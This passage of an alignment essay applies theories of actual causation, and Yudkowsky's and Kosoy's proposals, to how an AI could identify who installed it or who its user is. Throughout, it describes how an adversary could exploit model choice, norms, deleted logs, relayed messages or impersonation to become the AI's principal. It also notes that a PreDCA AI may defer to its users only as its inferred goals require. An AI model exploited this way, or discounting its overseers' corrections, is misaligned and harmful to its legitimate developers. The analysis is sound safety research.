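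Beckers proved in 2026 that their latest definition, a factual one, is equivalent to one of their regularity definitions and also to a counterfactual one. The main step in the proof starts with facts that, together with the candidate cause, imply the outcome. If the same facts together with the candidate's absence also implied the outcome, they would imply it by themselves, because the candidate is either present or absent. So the facts do not imply the outcome by themselves exactly when they do not imply it together with the candidate's absence. Ackermans (2025), in *Factual Difference-Making is Equivalent to a Counterfactual Theory*, had already shown that the latest definition is equivalent to a partly counterfactual one.

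Beckers grants that two theories may agree on every case and still differ about what makes something a cause, but says that Andreas and Günther defend the factual approach mainly by its verdicts, which a counterfactual definition can match exactly. For an AI, the verdicts are all that matter. A cautious designer might want the AI to accept someone as its installer only when several independent theories agree, and the proof means that these three would count as one theory.

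The latest definition separates early preemption from the switch. In early preemption, we keep the fact that the adversary's installer did not run and set aside the fact that its program was in place. This leaves open whether the developers sent anything. If we add that they did, it follows that the AI runs, so the developers are a cause. In the switch, the fact that the second server stayed idle implies that the operator chose the first. We cannot keep this fact while leaving the choice open, so the operator is not a cause.

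But we may set a fact aside only if it is more "deviant" than its opposite, for instance because it violates a moral norm. Beckers sees a dilemma here. Three of the earlier papers treated the difference between switches and early preemption as purely structural. If that is right, the later definitions give wrong results for some other ways of modelling a switch. If the difference instead depends on what is deviant, the definitions give wrong results for backups that are not deviant, as when a supervisor stands ready to take over from a trainee surgeon who saves a patient. We cannot set the supervisor's readiness aside, so the trainee's operation does not count as a cause of the patient's survival. Hitchcock's trainee assassin does count as a cause, although the two stories have the same structure.

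Andreas and Günther could take the second option and say that norms affect what people call a cause. *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013) likewise relies on a ranking of what is normal to separate preemption from a case with the same structure. But that gives no reason to deny that the surgeon saved the patient. The structural option also has problems. *What Does it Take to Make a Difference?* (2025) shows that one of Andreas and Günther's definitions can count an event as a cause even when no causal path leads from it to the outcome. An AI using such a definition could end up serving someone who had no effect on it.

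### Intermediaries who could have done something else

The delivery company's operator had only two options, and both led to the same result. Real intermediaries can usually also refuse to deliver. If S = 2 means refusing, then setting S to 2 stops the AI from running, so S = 1 becomes a but-for cause. Under every definition in the table, the operator is then a cause. The operator could also become a cause by secretly disabling the second server before choosing the first. A better theory of switches wouldn't change this, because whether the AI runs really does depend on the operator.

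The contrastive question, why the AI runs with this instruction rather than another, is more useful here. If the developers had written "make paperclips", the operator would have delivered that, and the AI would have run with it. If the file carries the developers' signature and the AI's machine rejects altered files, the operator can block the instruction but cannot replace it. In that case, the plain but-for test, applied to the contrastive question, picks out the developers and not the operator. It also picks out the developers when an adversary's backup is waiting or the adversary's installer arrives second, because the AI would still have run with whatever the developers sent.

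Without the signature, the operator could have replaced the file, so whether the AI has this instruction or another depends on the operator leaving the file alone. Even with the signature, the but-for test would fail if an adversary, like Frankfurt's neuroscientist, stood ready to correct the developers' choice, because the AI would have ended up with the same instruction whatever they chose.

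## How the choice of variables changes the verdict

An AI trying to work out who installed it may not know whose installer reached the server first, or how the server ranks signatures. Suppose it knows only whether the developers acted (H), whether the adversary acted (A) and whether it is running (G). Then no definition of actual causation can pick out the developers.

### Four histories with one equation

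In early preemption, D = H, B = A ∧ ¬H and G = D ∨ B. Substituting the first two equations into the third removes D and B:

G = H ∨ (A ∧ ¬H) = H ∨ A

In late preemption, B = A ∧ ¬D, but since D = H, the result is still G = H ∨ A. In trumping, if each party submits either the instruction or nothing, the AI runs when at least one submits it, so again G = H ∨ A. A tie between two installers has this equation from the start. In all four cases, H, A and G are all 1.

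A definition that uses only the equations and the values therefore gives the same verdict in all four cases. It must also give the same verdict on the developers and the adversary, even on a day when the adversary installed the AI first, because swapping H and A leaves the equation unchanged. Experiments on H and A don't distinguish the cases either, because in every case the AI fails to run only if we stop both parties.

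The table compares this coarse model with the detailed ones. "Each" means each party's act is a cause by itself, and "together" means only the pair is a cause. In the trumping column, instructions are three-valued, and the question is why the AI runs with this particular instruction.

| Definition | Only H, A and G | Early preemption | Late preemption | Trumping | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| But-for test | neither | neither | neither | H | neither |
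| Lewis's chains | neither | H | neither | H | neither |
| Halpern–Pearl (2001, 2005) | each | H | H | each | each |
| Halpern–Pearl (2015) | together | H | H | H | together |
| NESS | each | H | H | H | each |
| Beckers–Vennekens, simplest form | each | neither | neither | H | each |
| Counterfactual NESS | each | H | H | H | each |
| Productive, separate witnesses | each | H | H | H | each |

Under most definitions, adding the extra variables means the adversary no longer counts as a cause in the cases of preemption, while the verdict on a real tie stays the same. But more detail doesn't always help. Under Beckers and Vennekens's simplest definition, both parties are causes in the coarse model, but neither is a cause in the detailed models of preemption.

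In *Actual causation and the art of modeling*, Halpern and Hitchcock suspect that new variables change a verdict only if they add a new causal route. In a tie, adding D and B only puts an extra step on each of the two existing routes to G. In preemption, it also adds a new route, through which the developers' act blocks the adversary's installer. Trumping doesn't fit this pattern, because the missing detail can lie in the values of H and A.

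### Preemption or switching

If we treat the adversary's readiness as a background condition, A is always 1 and the coarse equation becomes G = H ∨ ¬H. The switch reduces to the same form when we remove the two servers from the model, since G = P₁ ∨ P₂ becomes G = S ∨ ¬S. Lee and Bareinboim conclude that any definition that excludes the operator of a switch must also exclude the developers in this coarse model. In their view, whether a case is preemption or switching depends on the model.

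In their file server example, the server may lock after the first file, overwrite earlier files or merge them. In each case, it ends up holding a file if Alice or Bob sent one. So if the outcome variable records only whether the server holds a file, all three versions have the same equation.

Given Bob's request, the server that locks will hold a file whether or not Alice sends hers. With the crude outcome variable, her request is therefore a switch between two ways of filling the server. If the variable instead records whose file the server holds, her request is a but-for cause and Bob's is preempted, even though the server is the same.

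A more detailed outcome could also make the operator a cause. If G records which of the two servers delivered the AI's instruction, the operator's choice is a but-for cause of G's value. Somebody therefore has to decide that the instruction's author matters and the server that delivered it doesn't. That decision is easy when the question is whom an AI should serve, but it comes from the purpose of the question, not from the causal structure.

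### Bogus prevention and what is normal

Conversely, people judge some cases differently even though their equations have the same form. In the story of the bodyguard and the unpoisoned coffee, the victim survives if there is no poison or there is an antidote, so the equation has the same form as the one for the forest fire. Most people accept the lightning and the match as causes of the fire, but few think the antidote caused the survival.

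An adversary could exploit this by putting a filter on the server that blocks a certain virus. Let F be 1 if the filter is in place and N be 1 if no virus arrives, so that G = N ∨ F. Suppose the filter is in place, no virus arrives, and the AI runs. Under the 2001 and 2005 versions of the Halpern–Pearl definition, and under Lee and Bareinboim's definition, the filter is a cause of the AI's running. Under the 2015 Halpern–Pearl version, the filter and the absence of a virus are a joint cause. The adversary therefore gains a share in the AI's origin under all of these definitions, even though the filter never blocked a virus.

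Since the equations are the same, Halpern and Hitchcock argue that a definition of causation must draw on something else. Hall, Hitchcock and Halpern have proposed using information about what is normal. In Halpern's version, every possible combination of values gets a rank, with 0 for the most normal. When we look for a witness, we may consider only situations at least as normal as what actually happened.

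In the coffee example, Halpern and Hitchcock give rank 0 to a cup with neither poison nor antidote, rank 1 to a cup with one of them and rank 2 to a cup with both. They say this ranking keeps the bodyguard from counting as a cause, because the test requires a poisoned cup. But the actual cup, with only the antidote, and the cup the test requires, with only poison, both have rank 1. The test is therefore allowed, and the bodyguard still counts as a cause. To exclude the bodyguard, we must rank poison as less normal than an antidote. That is reasonable, but the verdict then depends on a fine comparison between two unusual events.

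The ranking is more convincing for failures to act. Suppose a hospital has 100 doctors, one of them is assigned to treat Billy, and nobody does. Any of the 100 could have treated him, so without norms all 100 omissions are causes of his staying ill. Halpern and Hitchcock give a lower rank to the assigned doctor treating Billy than to what happened, and a higher rank to another doctor treating him, so only the assigned doctor's omission counts as a cause. An AI needs something similar, because otherwise everybody who could have switched off the server at noon and didn't is a cause of its running.

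According to Halpern and Hitchcock, the norms can come from what happens most often, from moral rules, from the policies of institutions or from the way a part is supposed to function. In one experiment they describe, a department let its administrative assistants, but not its professors, take pens from the office. When a professor and an assistant each took one, people were more likely to name the professor as a cause of the resulting problem.

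Thomas Blanchard and Jonathan Schaffer have objected that better variables make norms unnecessary. For the coffee, the missing variable is whether the antidote neutralised any poison, and for the server it is whether the filter removed a virus. Call this C:

C = F ∧ ¬N  
G = N ∨ C

These equations have the same form as those for early preemption. The absence of a virus takes the developers' place, and the filter is the unused backup. The actual value of C is 0, and under the 2005 and 2015 versions, the adversary no longer has any part in causing the AI to run.

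Halpern (2014), in *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation*, agrees that the extra variable is arguably the better solution here, but he still wants to keep norms. He points out that people use norms when they judge causes, that norms let us call one cause better than another, and that nobody has proved that extra variables can always replace them. These are good reasons to keep norms in an account of human judgement. For an AI under attack, Blanchard and Schaffer's approach looks safer, because the AI can check a log to see whether a filter removed a virus, but it can't settle what is normal that way.

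### One equation, several mechanisms

Extra variables bring difficulties of their own. Suppose the server has a setting S. It installs the developers' file if S is 1 and the adversary's if S is 0. Both files are present and S is 1:

G = (S ∧ H) ∨ (¬S ∧ A)

Halpern discusses a case with this equation, which he takes from Wolfgang Spohn. The 2005 definition counts the adversary's file as a cause, because the AI's running would depend on it if S were 0. Adding a variable for each installation, D = S ∧ H and B = ¬S ∧ A, removes the adversary. But Halpern also shows that we can write the same equation in another way:

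G = (H ∧ (A ∨ S)) ∨ (¬H ∧ A ∧ ¬S)

Here the presence of the developers' file selects the rule, and A = 1 is one way to satisfy it. If we add a variable for each half of this version, the adversary's file is a cause again. The two versions give the same result for every combination of H, A and S.

Halpern calls such additions "structuring" variables and says they need not correspond to any physical part. This is worrying for an AI, which could not find them by inspecting the server. But he also says that adding a variable commits us to being able to intervene on it, and the AI can check whether such interventions are possible. If the developers' and the adversary's installers are separate processes, and either can crash without the other, then D and B describe the server, unlike the halves of the second equation.

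*Actual causality in fault trees* (2026) has an example where this check matters. Fault trees are diagrams that engineers use to trace a system's failure to the failure of its parts. In a model of a doorbell, one part's state is a cause under the original Halpern–Pearl definition but stops being one when the modeller adds a variable that only combines two existing ones. The two models are logically equivalent. If the new variable is only an abbreviation, it can't be intervened on separately, so by Halpern's rule it doesn't belong in the model.

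These problems grow with the number of parties. Clark Glymour and co-authors complained in a 2010 essay that researchers test theories of causation on a few small examples, and Beckers shares their doubts. An on/off outcome that depends on five on/off variables could follow any of 2³² equations, about four billion, and the literature discusses very few of them. In one of the essay's examples, five people on a ranch vote on whether to go on a round-up. Two vote to go and three vote to stay, but under a complicated voting rule they go. Halpern finds that in the simplest model the 2005 definition counts all five votes as causes of the decision to go. If the model includes variables for the parts of the rule, the three votes to stay no longer count as causes, but they count again if the same rule is divided in a different and equally accurate way. The same ambiguity could arise for an AI whose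 installation needed approval from five keyholders.

### What makes a model acceptable

Halpern and Hitchcock hold that the choice of variables is partly subjective, but that once the modeller has chosen them, the world determines which equations correctly describe the effects of interventions. Their criteria rule out choices of variables that lead to misleading or impossible equations.

Different variables must not be logically related. "Martha says hello" and "Martha says hello loudly" can't both be variables, because no intervention could make the second true and the first false. The values of a single variable must also exclude one another. If we replaced D and B with one variable for "whose installer got in", the model could not represent a day when both got in or neither did. We also could no longer hold B at 0 while changing D, so this model of late preemption would have no witness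 for the developers.

The usual model of a railway switch fails the first criterion, because a train can't be on both tracks. Halpern and Hitchcock would use variables for whether each track is blocked. The version with two servers does better, since both servers could install the AI.

Events at different times need different variables. Suppose the developers will install the AI tonight unless it is already running. Let H represent whether they install it and G whether it is running, with no time specified. Then H = ¬G and G = H, which no values satisfy. Using separate variables for whether the AI is running in the morning and in the evening removes the contradiction.

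Hall gives an example of a poor choice of variables, adapted here to installers. The developers (H) start one AI (G₁) and the adversary (A) starts another (G₂) on an unrelated server, so G₁ = H and G₂ = A. Now replace H with a variable X that is 1 if the two parties did the same thing and 0 otherwise. The developers' AI then runs exactly when X and A have the same value. In this new model, setting A to 0 while X stays at 1 stops the developers' AI, so the adversary is a but-for cause of an AI it had nothing to do with. Hall calls the corresponding result in his example "plainly silly". Halpern replies that it is silly only if the first model is right, and he describes an opinion poll where a model of the second kind would be correct.

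An experiment can decide between these models. If we stop the adversary and the developers' AI keeps running, the model with X is false. No such experiment counts against G = H ∨ A, which is true of all four histories and has properly independent variables. The criteria therefore protect an AI much better against false models than against incomplete ones like this one.

### Whether adding variables ever settles the matter

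If models can be incomplete, a natural response is to keep adding variables until the verdict stops changing. Halpern and Hitchcock suggest that a lawyer could defend a model by arguing that further variables would not change its verdict. Halpern later investigated whether the verdict always stops changing eventually.

He considers only additions consistent with what we already know. A *conservative extension* of a model adds variables but keeps the same background conditions, and whenever we set all but one of the original variables, the remaining one takes the same value as in the original model. The detailed models of early preemption, late preemption and a tie are all conservative extensions of G = H ∨ A.

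Halpern proves that under the 2005 definition, without norms, the verdict may never settle. The same event can alternate between being a cause and not being one in an endless series of models, each a conservative extension of the one before. In the first model of the adversary's filter, the filter and the AI are unconnected, so the filter is not a cause. The second model adds N, for the absence of a virus. Under the definition, we can then suppose that a virus arrived, which makes the filter a cause. The third adds a variable Y that always copies N unless we intervene, and a rule that an AI protected by the filter stops if N and Y disagree. If we now suppose a virus and return only one of the two variables to its actual value, the AI stops in spite of the filter. The definition rules this out, so the filter is no longer a cause. Adding another two variables in the same way, one at a time,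 makes the filter a cause again and then not a cause.

Verdicts are more stable when the model includes norms. Suppose it is always less normal for a new variable to depart from its equation than for things to go as they actually did. Halpern proves that a conservative extension then can't turn a single event that is not a cause into a cause, though it can still turn a cause into a non-cause. Several events taken together may go from non-cause to cause, but if they start as a cause and then stop being one, they can't become a cause again.

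These theorems concern the 2005 definition, and the 2015 version lacks this stability. Under the 2015 version, H alone is not a cause in the coarse model, but it becomes one when we add D and B. The witness that makes H a cause holds B, the adversary's installer, at 0 even though the developers have sent nothing, which contradicts the equation for B. Halpern's assumption about norms would disallow that witness and leave the developers and the adversary as joint candidates. A designer who wants the 2015 version's verdict on preemption therefore can't also have this stability.

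Halpern himself calls the assumption strong, but argues that variables we haven't noticed usually have their expected values and matter only in very unusual circumstances, since otherwise we would probably have noticed them. This is plausible for rocks and bottles, but a program waiting on a server may have gone unnoticed because somebody hid it.

Lee and Bareinboim show that under their definition, the verdict in Halpern's series settles on "not a cause" without any appeal to norms. Their proof covers a limited class of models, and they leave open whether verdicts stay the same under all conservative extensions. The table shows that the verdict on the adversary in the coarse model changes under at least one such extension.

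### Theories that try not to depend on the model

Dmitri Gallow's 2021 theory aims to be model-invariant, meaning that its verdicts should not change when inessential variables are removed. The restriction to inessential variables matters because a theory whose verdicts never changed when any variable was removed would have to treat both kinds of preemption like a tie, since removing D and B from each leaves the same model. Beckers also lists Gallow's theory among those that rely on what is deviant, so an adversary could still manipulate the norms it depends on.

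*Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) starts from the true model instead. It defines one event as a cause of another if the second depends on the first in some permitted simplification of that model. Because the definition considers all permitted simplifications, a modeller can't change the verdict by choosing a convenient one. But the AI must already have the true model, and Lee and Bareinboim found in their comparison that the definition fails on the switch.

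Halpern and Pass define causation without causal models. They count an event as a cause if the outcome would not have occurred without it, given some true statement from a permitted set. If the set contains only simple facts such as "B = 0", alone or joined by "and", the definition agrees with the 2015 version when we apply it to a causal model. The result changes if the set also contains statements with "or". In late preemption, the statement "the developers' installer or the adversary's failed to get in" is true. Taking this as given, we may consider a case where the adversary sent nothing and neither installer got in. The AI doesn't run in that case, so the adversary becomes a cause. If every "or" statement is allowed, everything that happened is a cause of the outcome.

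Their definition also depends on which alternative situations are most like the actual one. If both parties acted because of the same announcement, the most similar situation without the adversary's installer may be one where nobody made the announcement and the developers sent nothing either. The adversary then counts as a cause even under a but-for test. The modeller no longer chooses variables, but somebody must still choose which statements are permitted and how to measure similarity.

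### When an adversary can influence the choice

Designers could fix the variables before the AI runs, for instance by requiring a record of which installer arrived first. This protects against the histories they have thought of. The protection may be weaker if the AI learns its own variables. If its training rewards accurate predictions made with few variables, training gives it no reason to keep D and B, because H and A already predict perfectly whether the AI runs.

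An adversary who lost the race benefits from a coarse model, and so has another reason to delete the record of arrivals. An adversary who took no part in the installation may prefer to add variables, such as an attack that some filter would have stopped. The 2015 version limits this benefit, because under it the filter is at most part of a joint cause. If the model also records whether the filter removed anything, the filter is not part of a cause at all.

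The adversary can also exploit norms. Poisoned coffee is abnormal only where poisoning is rare, and an adversary can make attacks on a server common. If the server is attacked on most days, the filter's witness, in which a virus arrives and there is no filter, may be normal enough to count. In that case, the adversary becomes a cause of the AI's running even on a day when the filter did nothing.

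The developers' act could fail to count as a cause even with no adversary present. Halpern and Hitchcock warn that a modeller can defeat any causal claim by ranking what happened as more normal than every alternative the test needs. If the developers reinstall the AI every day at noon, a day when they don't is less normal than a day when they do. The test isn't allowed to consider the less normal day, so their act is not a cause of the AI's running, even in the simplest model, G = H.

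Designers could avoid this result by ranking causes by how normal their best witnesses are, without excluding any. The developers would still be a cause, though a low-ranked one. Designers could also take norms from written policy instead of from how often things happen, since an adversary can change frequencies more easily than a company's rules. But this gives them one more description to get right in advance.

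A definition with no norms, such as Lee and Bareinboim's or the plain 2015 version, prevents the adversary from influencing the verdict through norms. But the model must then contain the variables that distinguish a working filter from an idle one, and an installer that got in from one that was locked out. If those variables are missing, the symmetry of G = H ∨ A gives some protection, because a model that treats the two parties alike can't produce the verdict that the adversary alone is the cause. An AI could therefore treat any verdict of "each", "together" or "neither" as unresolved and serve nobody until it had more detail. An adversary who deleted the logs could then stop the AI from serving anyone, but would need a detailed, false model to take it over.

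## Proposals that identify an AI's makers or user by a causal test

Most definitions of actual causation aim to match people's judgements about cases involving rocks, assassins and railway switches. Yudkowsky and Kosoy instead wanted an AI that could identify the people behind its own goals, and neither adopted one of those definitions. Yudkowsky has the AI study its actual history, but relies on moral judgement to decide which parts count. Kosoy gives an exact causal test, but it picks out everyone who could have stopped the AI, even if they had no part in making it.

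### Causal validity semantics

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky describes an AI as the end of a causal chain. The programmers' personal philosophies led to their decisions, the decisions to their keystrokes, the keystrokes to the AI's initial state, and that state to its present one. Under what he calls causal validity semantics, the AI treats its goals, and even its own code, as valid only to the extent that this chain passed on what the programmers intended. If something disturbed the chain, the AI tries to restore what would have resulted without the disturbance.

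Yudkowsky calls such a disturbance an extraneous cause. An AI typing "friendly" might find that a "q" has appeared after "fr". It may check whether "frqendly" is somehow better, but normally it just deletes the "q" and carries on. Extraneous causes can also come between a programmer's intention and the AI, as when the programmer hits the wrong key, writes a buggy line, or produces a design that works exactly as written but doesn't do what he or she pictured. Radiation that flips a bit in the AI's memory is another example.

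To recognise any of these, the AI must distinguish what the programmers typed from what they meant. Yudkowsky suggests teaching it this with spelling mistakes. A programmer types "You have been Fierndly", corrects it, and explains that the first version was a slip. The AI can then model the intention and the keystrokes as separate steps, with possible errors between them. Later lessons would use mistakes in the programmer's thinking, starting with simple factual errors.

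The AI is supposed to trace what did happen, not what would have happened. Someone else might have typed the same lines if the programmer had not, but the history contains only the person who typed them. An adversary's waiting program therefore should not cancel the developers' claim, as it does under the but-for test. But Yudkowsky gives no procedure for deciding whose act caused the result when two parties acted. For him, the complete explanation of an event is its past light cone, everything from which light could have reached it. That includes the idle program, the installer that arrived too late, and everybody who chose not to interfere. He remarks that an AI's existence depends on no asteroid having hit the Earth, while its specific content does not seem to. This is close to asking the contrastive question of why the AI has this goal rather than another. That question deals with many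 of the adversary's tricks, but he doesn't develop the remark into a test.

### What makes a cause valid

The chain of causes doesn't show which of them are valid. Yudkowsky starts from a rule he thinks is built deeply into human thought: "Effects cannot have greater validity than their causes." If the programmers lied to the AI, everything that rests on their word loses its support. But the rule leaves no way for validity to begin. There were no valid causes before life on Earth, and there are some now, so at some stage an invalid cause must have had a valid effect.

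Yudkowsky answers that if the rule eliminates everything, it also eliminates itself and any reason for applying it. The AI then falls back on what he calls shapers, the principles people use to choose between moral views, such as a dislike of circular arguments. It learns these from its programmers and uses the whole network of them to judge each part, including the history that produced the network. He admits that he is "still slightly shaky on this part".

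This approach may work well enough for a flipped bit, since none of the AI's other principles would support the change. It works less well for identifying makers, because an adversary who builds an AI and teaches it their own principles has also given it the standard it will use to judge the adversary.

Comparing the result with the programmers' intentions also fails to expose the preemptor in the installation example, because the AI's instruction is worded exactly as the developers intended. To notice that the instruction now refers to the adversary, the AI would have to know whose intentions to consult, which is what it was trying to find out.

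Yudkowsky could reply that the installer's identity shouldn't matter so much. He wants the AI's goals to rest ultimately on what nearly all humans share, rather than on its programmers' personal views. He imagines combining everyone's preferences, so that selfish ones largely cancel out because each favours a different person, while altruistic ones add up. An adversary is human too, so an AI that traced its goals back far enough through the adversary would arrive at much the same goals as one that traced them through the developers. This idea is attractive, but it protects only an AI that already has this design. An AI that simply serves its installer would trace its goals no further than that person.

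In *Re*, a mailing list message, Yudkowsky (2002) imagines a programmer teaching an AI to spot a badly built goal system. If the programmers are horrified by what they have made, the AI should take this as a sign that an invalid cause has come between their design and the result. The sign is fallible because selfish programmers might be horrified to find that their AI had become altruistic, and the AI could be right. The programmer separates the two cases by asking whether the horrified people would change their minds if they became more intelligent.

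Until the AI is well beyond human intelligence, it should normally defer to its programmers. If it defers when they are wrong, someone can probably correct the mistake later, but that may not be possible if it refuses when they are right. This advice is sensible, but it assumes that the AI knows who its programmers are. An intruder could pose as one and pretend to be horrified by a system that was working perfectly.

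Yudkowsky was tentatively ready to call the scheme "structurally inescapable", because the AI should be able to see any failure he could imagine as a fallible programmer's error. He had held this view since 2000 and considered two years a fairly good record, though nobody had yet built such an AI.

### PreDCA

Kosoy's proposal dates from 2022. Its original name, PreDCA, stands for Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance. For each hypothesis about the universe that the AI entertains, it takes three steps:

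1. Find the AI's precursors, the agents that could have kept it from running.
2. Classify them. If one of them is clearly not a human, an animal or an earlier AI, discard the hypothesis. Otherwise, work out which precursors are human.
3. Assist the human precursors by pursuing some combination of their goals.

The proposal relies on infra-Bayesian physicalism. In this theory, a hypothesis describes the whole universe from the outside, with the AI somewhere in it, and covers both the physical world and the outputs of programs. A hypothesis may leave some matters open without giving them probabilities, and the AI then plans for the worst of the open possibilities.

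To find agents, the AI must first work out which programs a hypothetical universe is running, counting human minds as programs. It does this with an operation that Kosoy calls the *bridge transform*. Roughly, a program is running if the physical world would have been different had the program's output been different. For example, if a robot turns left when a program outputs 0 and right when it outputs 1, the robot's movements depend on the output, so the program is running.

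The AI then estimates which of these programs are agents and what they want. Take a program and a possible goal, written as a utility function that gives each outcome a score. Let *p* be the probability that a policy chosen at random would score at least as well as the program's actual behaviour. The program's intelligence relative to that goal is

g = −log *p*

With logarithms to base 2, g is about 20 if only one policy in a million does as well. On this measure alone, almost anything would score highly, since even a rock perfectly achieves the goal of doing exactly what that rock does. The AI therefore favours goals with short descriptions, and a goal that specifies every detail of the rock's behaviour has a very long one.

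### The precursor test

Kosoy's definition of a precursor, with the candidate agent called X, is as follows:

*X is a precursor of the AI under a hypothesis if there is some policy σ such that, if X had followed σ, the AI's program would not have run.*

A policy specifies what to do in every situation, so σ can differ from X's actual behaviour in any way X was capable of. The but-for test, as applied so far, changed only one act.

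In the model of early preemption, the only thing the developers can do is send their installer or not send it. If these really were their only options, they would fail the precursor test as well, because the adversary's installer would start the AI whenever they sent nothing. But real developers can do more than that. Let K be 1 if they switch off the server. The last equation then becomes

G = (D ∨ B) ∧ ¬K

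Any policy that sets K to 1 makes G 0, whatever backup the adversary has ready. The developers are therefore precursors, and the backup no longer keeps the test from identifying them. They could also have stopped the AI by never training it.

The adversary passes the test for the same reason. Somebody who can put a program on the server can probably also crash the server, so the adversary is a precursor even though the program stayed idle. If the adversary installs the AI first and the developers arrive too late, both are precursors again. The 2015 Halpern–Pearl definition returned the developers in the first case and the adversary in the second. The precursor test can't distinguish these cases because it measures power over the AI's existence, and the parties may have the same power whoever acts first.

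In some stranger examples from the alignment researcher Martín Soto, the developers' cat is a precursor if it could have chewed through the power cable, and so are distant aliens if they could have invaded the Earth long ago.

| Party | Installed the AI | Could have stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| developers who act first | yes | yes |
| adversary whose backup stays idle | no | yes |
| cat near the power cable | no | yes |
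| aliens who could have invaded | no | yes |
| employee who can only press "install", with a replacement standing by | yes | no |

The employee in the last line installed the AI, but no policy available to that employee would have prevented its installation, because the replacement would have pressed the button instead. The Halpern–Pearl definition identifies this employee by holding the replacement's inaction fixed. So the precursor test can still miss an installer who has a backup and few other options.

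### A share for every human

Kosoy expects the first step to find too many agents, so the second step sorts them with a classifier. It would label humans "benign" and other creatures in the AI's ordinary past "irrelevant". It would label a precursor "malign" if it looked like the source of a false history, in which some other agent computes what the AI observes. When she proposed this, she had no concrete plan for building a good enough classifier, and she thought building one would need help from outside computer science. But even a perfect classifier would not exclude the adversary in the installation example, because the adversary is human and would count as benign.

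The AI would then pursue the adversary's goals along with everyone else's. Kosoy notes that the human precursors could include anyone who ever lived, and perhaps some earlier hominids. The adversary would therefore have only a tiny share. The test counts agents, not their actions, so the adversary could not increase that share by installing the AI first, sending 99 installers or editing the server's ranking of signatures.

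This is an advantage for an AI meant to serve humanity, because the better definitions of actual causation would have the AI serve only a successful preemptor. It doesn't help an AI meant to serve its developers, since their share would be just as small. Much also depends on how the AI combines everyone's goals, which Kosoy left open. One of her suggestions for combining results across hypotheses is a vote on what the AI should do, with each hypothesis weighted by its prior probability.

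The proposal also gives the AI no reason to manipulate people into wanting something easier. A person whose existence depends on what the AI does can't be a precursor, so if the AI changed somebody, it would still have to pursue the goals the person had before.

However, a mistake could be hard to reverse. One weakness Kosoy lists is that once the AI is confident it has found and classified its precursors, it will defer to its users only as far as its inferred goals require. In Yudkowsky's scheme, the programmers' horror would at least have given the AI a reason to stop and reconsider.

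### When the AI is certain who made it

Kosoy pointed out another difficulty with the definition. Suppose a hypothesis states that the developers created the AI. To test whether they are its precursors, the AI must consider what would have happened if they had followed a policy of not creating it. But that contradicts the hypothesis, and in the original theory the result is an empty hypothesis that describes no world. The test then has no answer, so it can fail for the most obvious precursors, the ones the AI is sure created it.

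Causal models avoid this problem because an intervention overrides the equation for the developers' act. Kosoy's original counterfactuals work more like adding a new fact to a hypothesis. This causes trouble when the hypothesis already determines what another agent did, but not when it leaves the matter open, as it normally does for the AI's own future actions.

Leaving open whether the AI is created isn't a complete solution either, because the worst possibility is then that the AI never exists, and nothing the AI does can improve on that. Kosoy thought that such a hypothesis might in effect drop out of consideration.

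Her first repair, *soft counterfactuals*, uses vaguer versions of the hypothesis, called coarsenings. "The developers sent their installer at noon and the AI ran" might become "the developers may or may not have sent an installer, and the AI ran if they did". Supposing that they sent nothing no longer contradicts this version. Kosoy would collect all the coarsenings the AI considers possible, give more weight to those that are simple to describe, apply the counterfactual to the whole collection and rescale the result.

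This should let the AI find its creators, but the choice of coarsenings now matters, much as the choice of variables does in a causal model. One coarsening might include that the adversary's program would take over if the developers sent nothing, and another might leave out the program. If sending the installer was the developers' only option, they are precursors under the second coarsening but not under the first. Each coarsening's weight depends on how simple it is in the AI's language for describing hypotheses, and that simplicity has nothing to do with who installed the AI.

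Kosoy later suggested a second repair, which she thought more elegant, in which the AI applies the bridge transform twice. The first application shows which programs the universe is running. The AI then keeps only the information about a chosen set of programs, such as its own, and applies the transform again with that information in place of the physical world. In symbols, Γ is the set of possible outputs of all programs, Φ is the set of possible physical worlds, and Δ is the set of possible outputs of the chosen programs. The hypothesis changes as follows, where 2^Γ and 2^Δ stand for the sets of all subsets of Γ and Δ:

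Γ × Φ → Γ × 2^Γ × Φ → Γ × 2^Δ → Γ × 2^Γ × 2^Δ

In the last expression, 2^Γ records which programs affect whether and how the chosen ones run. The first application tests whether a different output from a program would have changed the world, while the second tests whether it would have changed *the AI's running*. As a check, Kosoy notes that if the chosen set contains every program, the result is the list of all running programs, as it should be. She was not sure which of two natural ways of doing the middle step was correct.

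This definition has the advantage of not needing a separate rule for counterfactuals about other agents. But it still tests for dependence, and it has no counterpart to the witness that holds an idle backup fixed. If the developers could only send their installer or not send it, and a backup was ready in case they didn't, the AI's running would carry no information about which they had done.

### Finding the user

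Kosoy also suggested a way to pick out only the AI's user, instead of everybody with the power to stop it. It uses mutual information, which measures in bits how much one quantity reveals about another. If the AI displays one of 256 symbols at random, somebody who reads the symbol receives 8 bits, while somebody who sees only that the screen is on receives none.

To test whether one agent affects another, we suppose that the first acts at random at some moment and measure the mutual information between its actions and what the second observes later. The AI applies this test in both directions, looking for agents that it could have affected since it started and that could in turn have affected it by some later time *t*. A person at the keyboard completes this loop within seconds. Aliens near another star would need more than eight years, because even the nearest one is over four light years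 away. The user is, to a first approximation, the precursor that completes the loop at the earliest *t*.

The loop is tighter from the AI to the user than from the user to the AI, because the user can see every symbol on the screen but the AI's sensors can't pick up every signal from the user's brain. Kosoy therefore suggests choosing *t* so that only the user should have completed the loop by then, and then selecting the agent with the most mutual information. The AI must still check that this agent is a precursor, because otherwise it could create a new agent and make that agent its user.

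This method excludes the idle backup, the cat and the aliens. However, it tests who is talking to the AI rather than who installed it. Suppose the adversary starts the AI remotely at eleven and says nothing to it, and the developers sit down at the terminal at noon. The developers complete the first loop, so they are the user even though the adversary installed the AI. The developers want this result, but the adversary could become the user instead by exchanging a single message with the AI at one minute past eleven.

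An adversary could also sit between the developers and the AI, reading every message and passing it on. The adversary would then complete the loop sooner than the developers and have at least as much mutual information with the AI. Kosoy's illustration avoids this by having the AI wake up in a room with the user, who can see all its outputs while the AI watches through a camera. This could work well, but much of the protection would then come from securing the room.

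### From PreDCA to Computational Superimitation

By 2023 Kosoy had developed PreDCA into Physicalist Superimitation. A superimitator receives a description of how a person behaves, infers what the person is trying to achieve, and pursues the same goals much more effectively, whereas an ordinary imitator tries to behave like the person and does about as well. Kosoy assumes a single user for simplicity, and the AI identifies that user by the tight causal loop. It infers the user's goals from the period before it began to influence the user, so it again has nothing to gain by changing the user.

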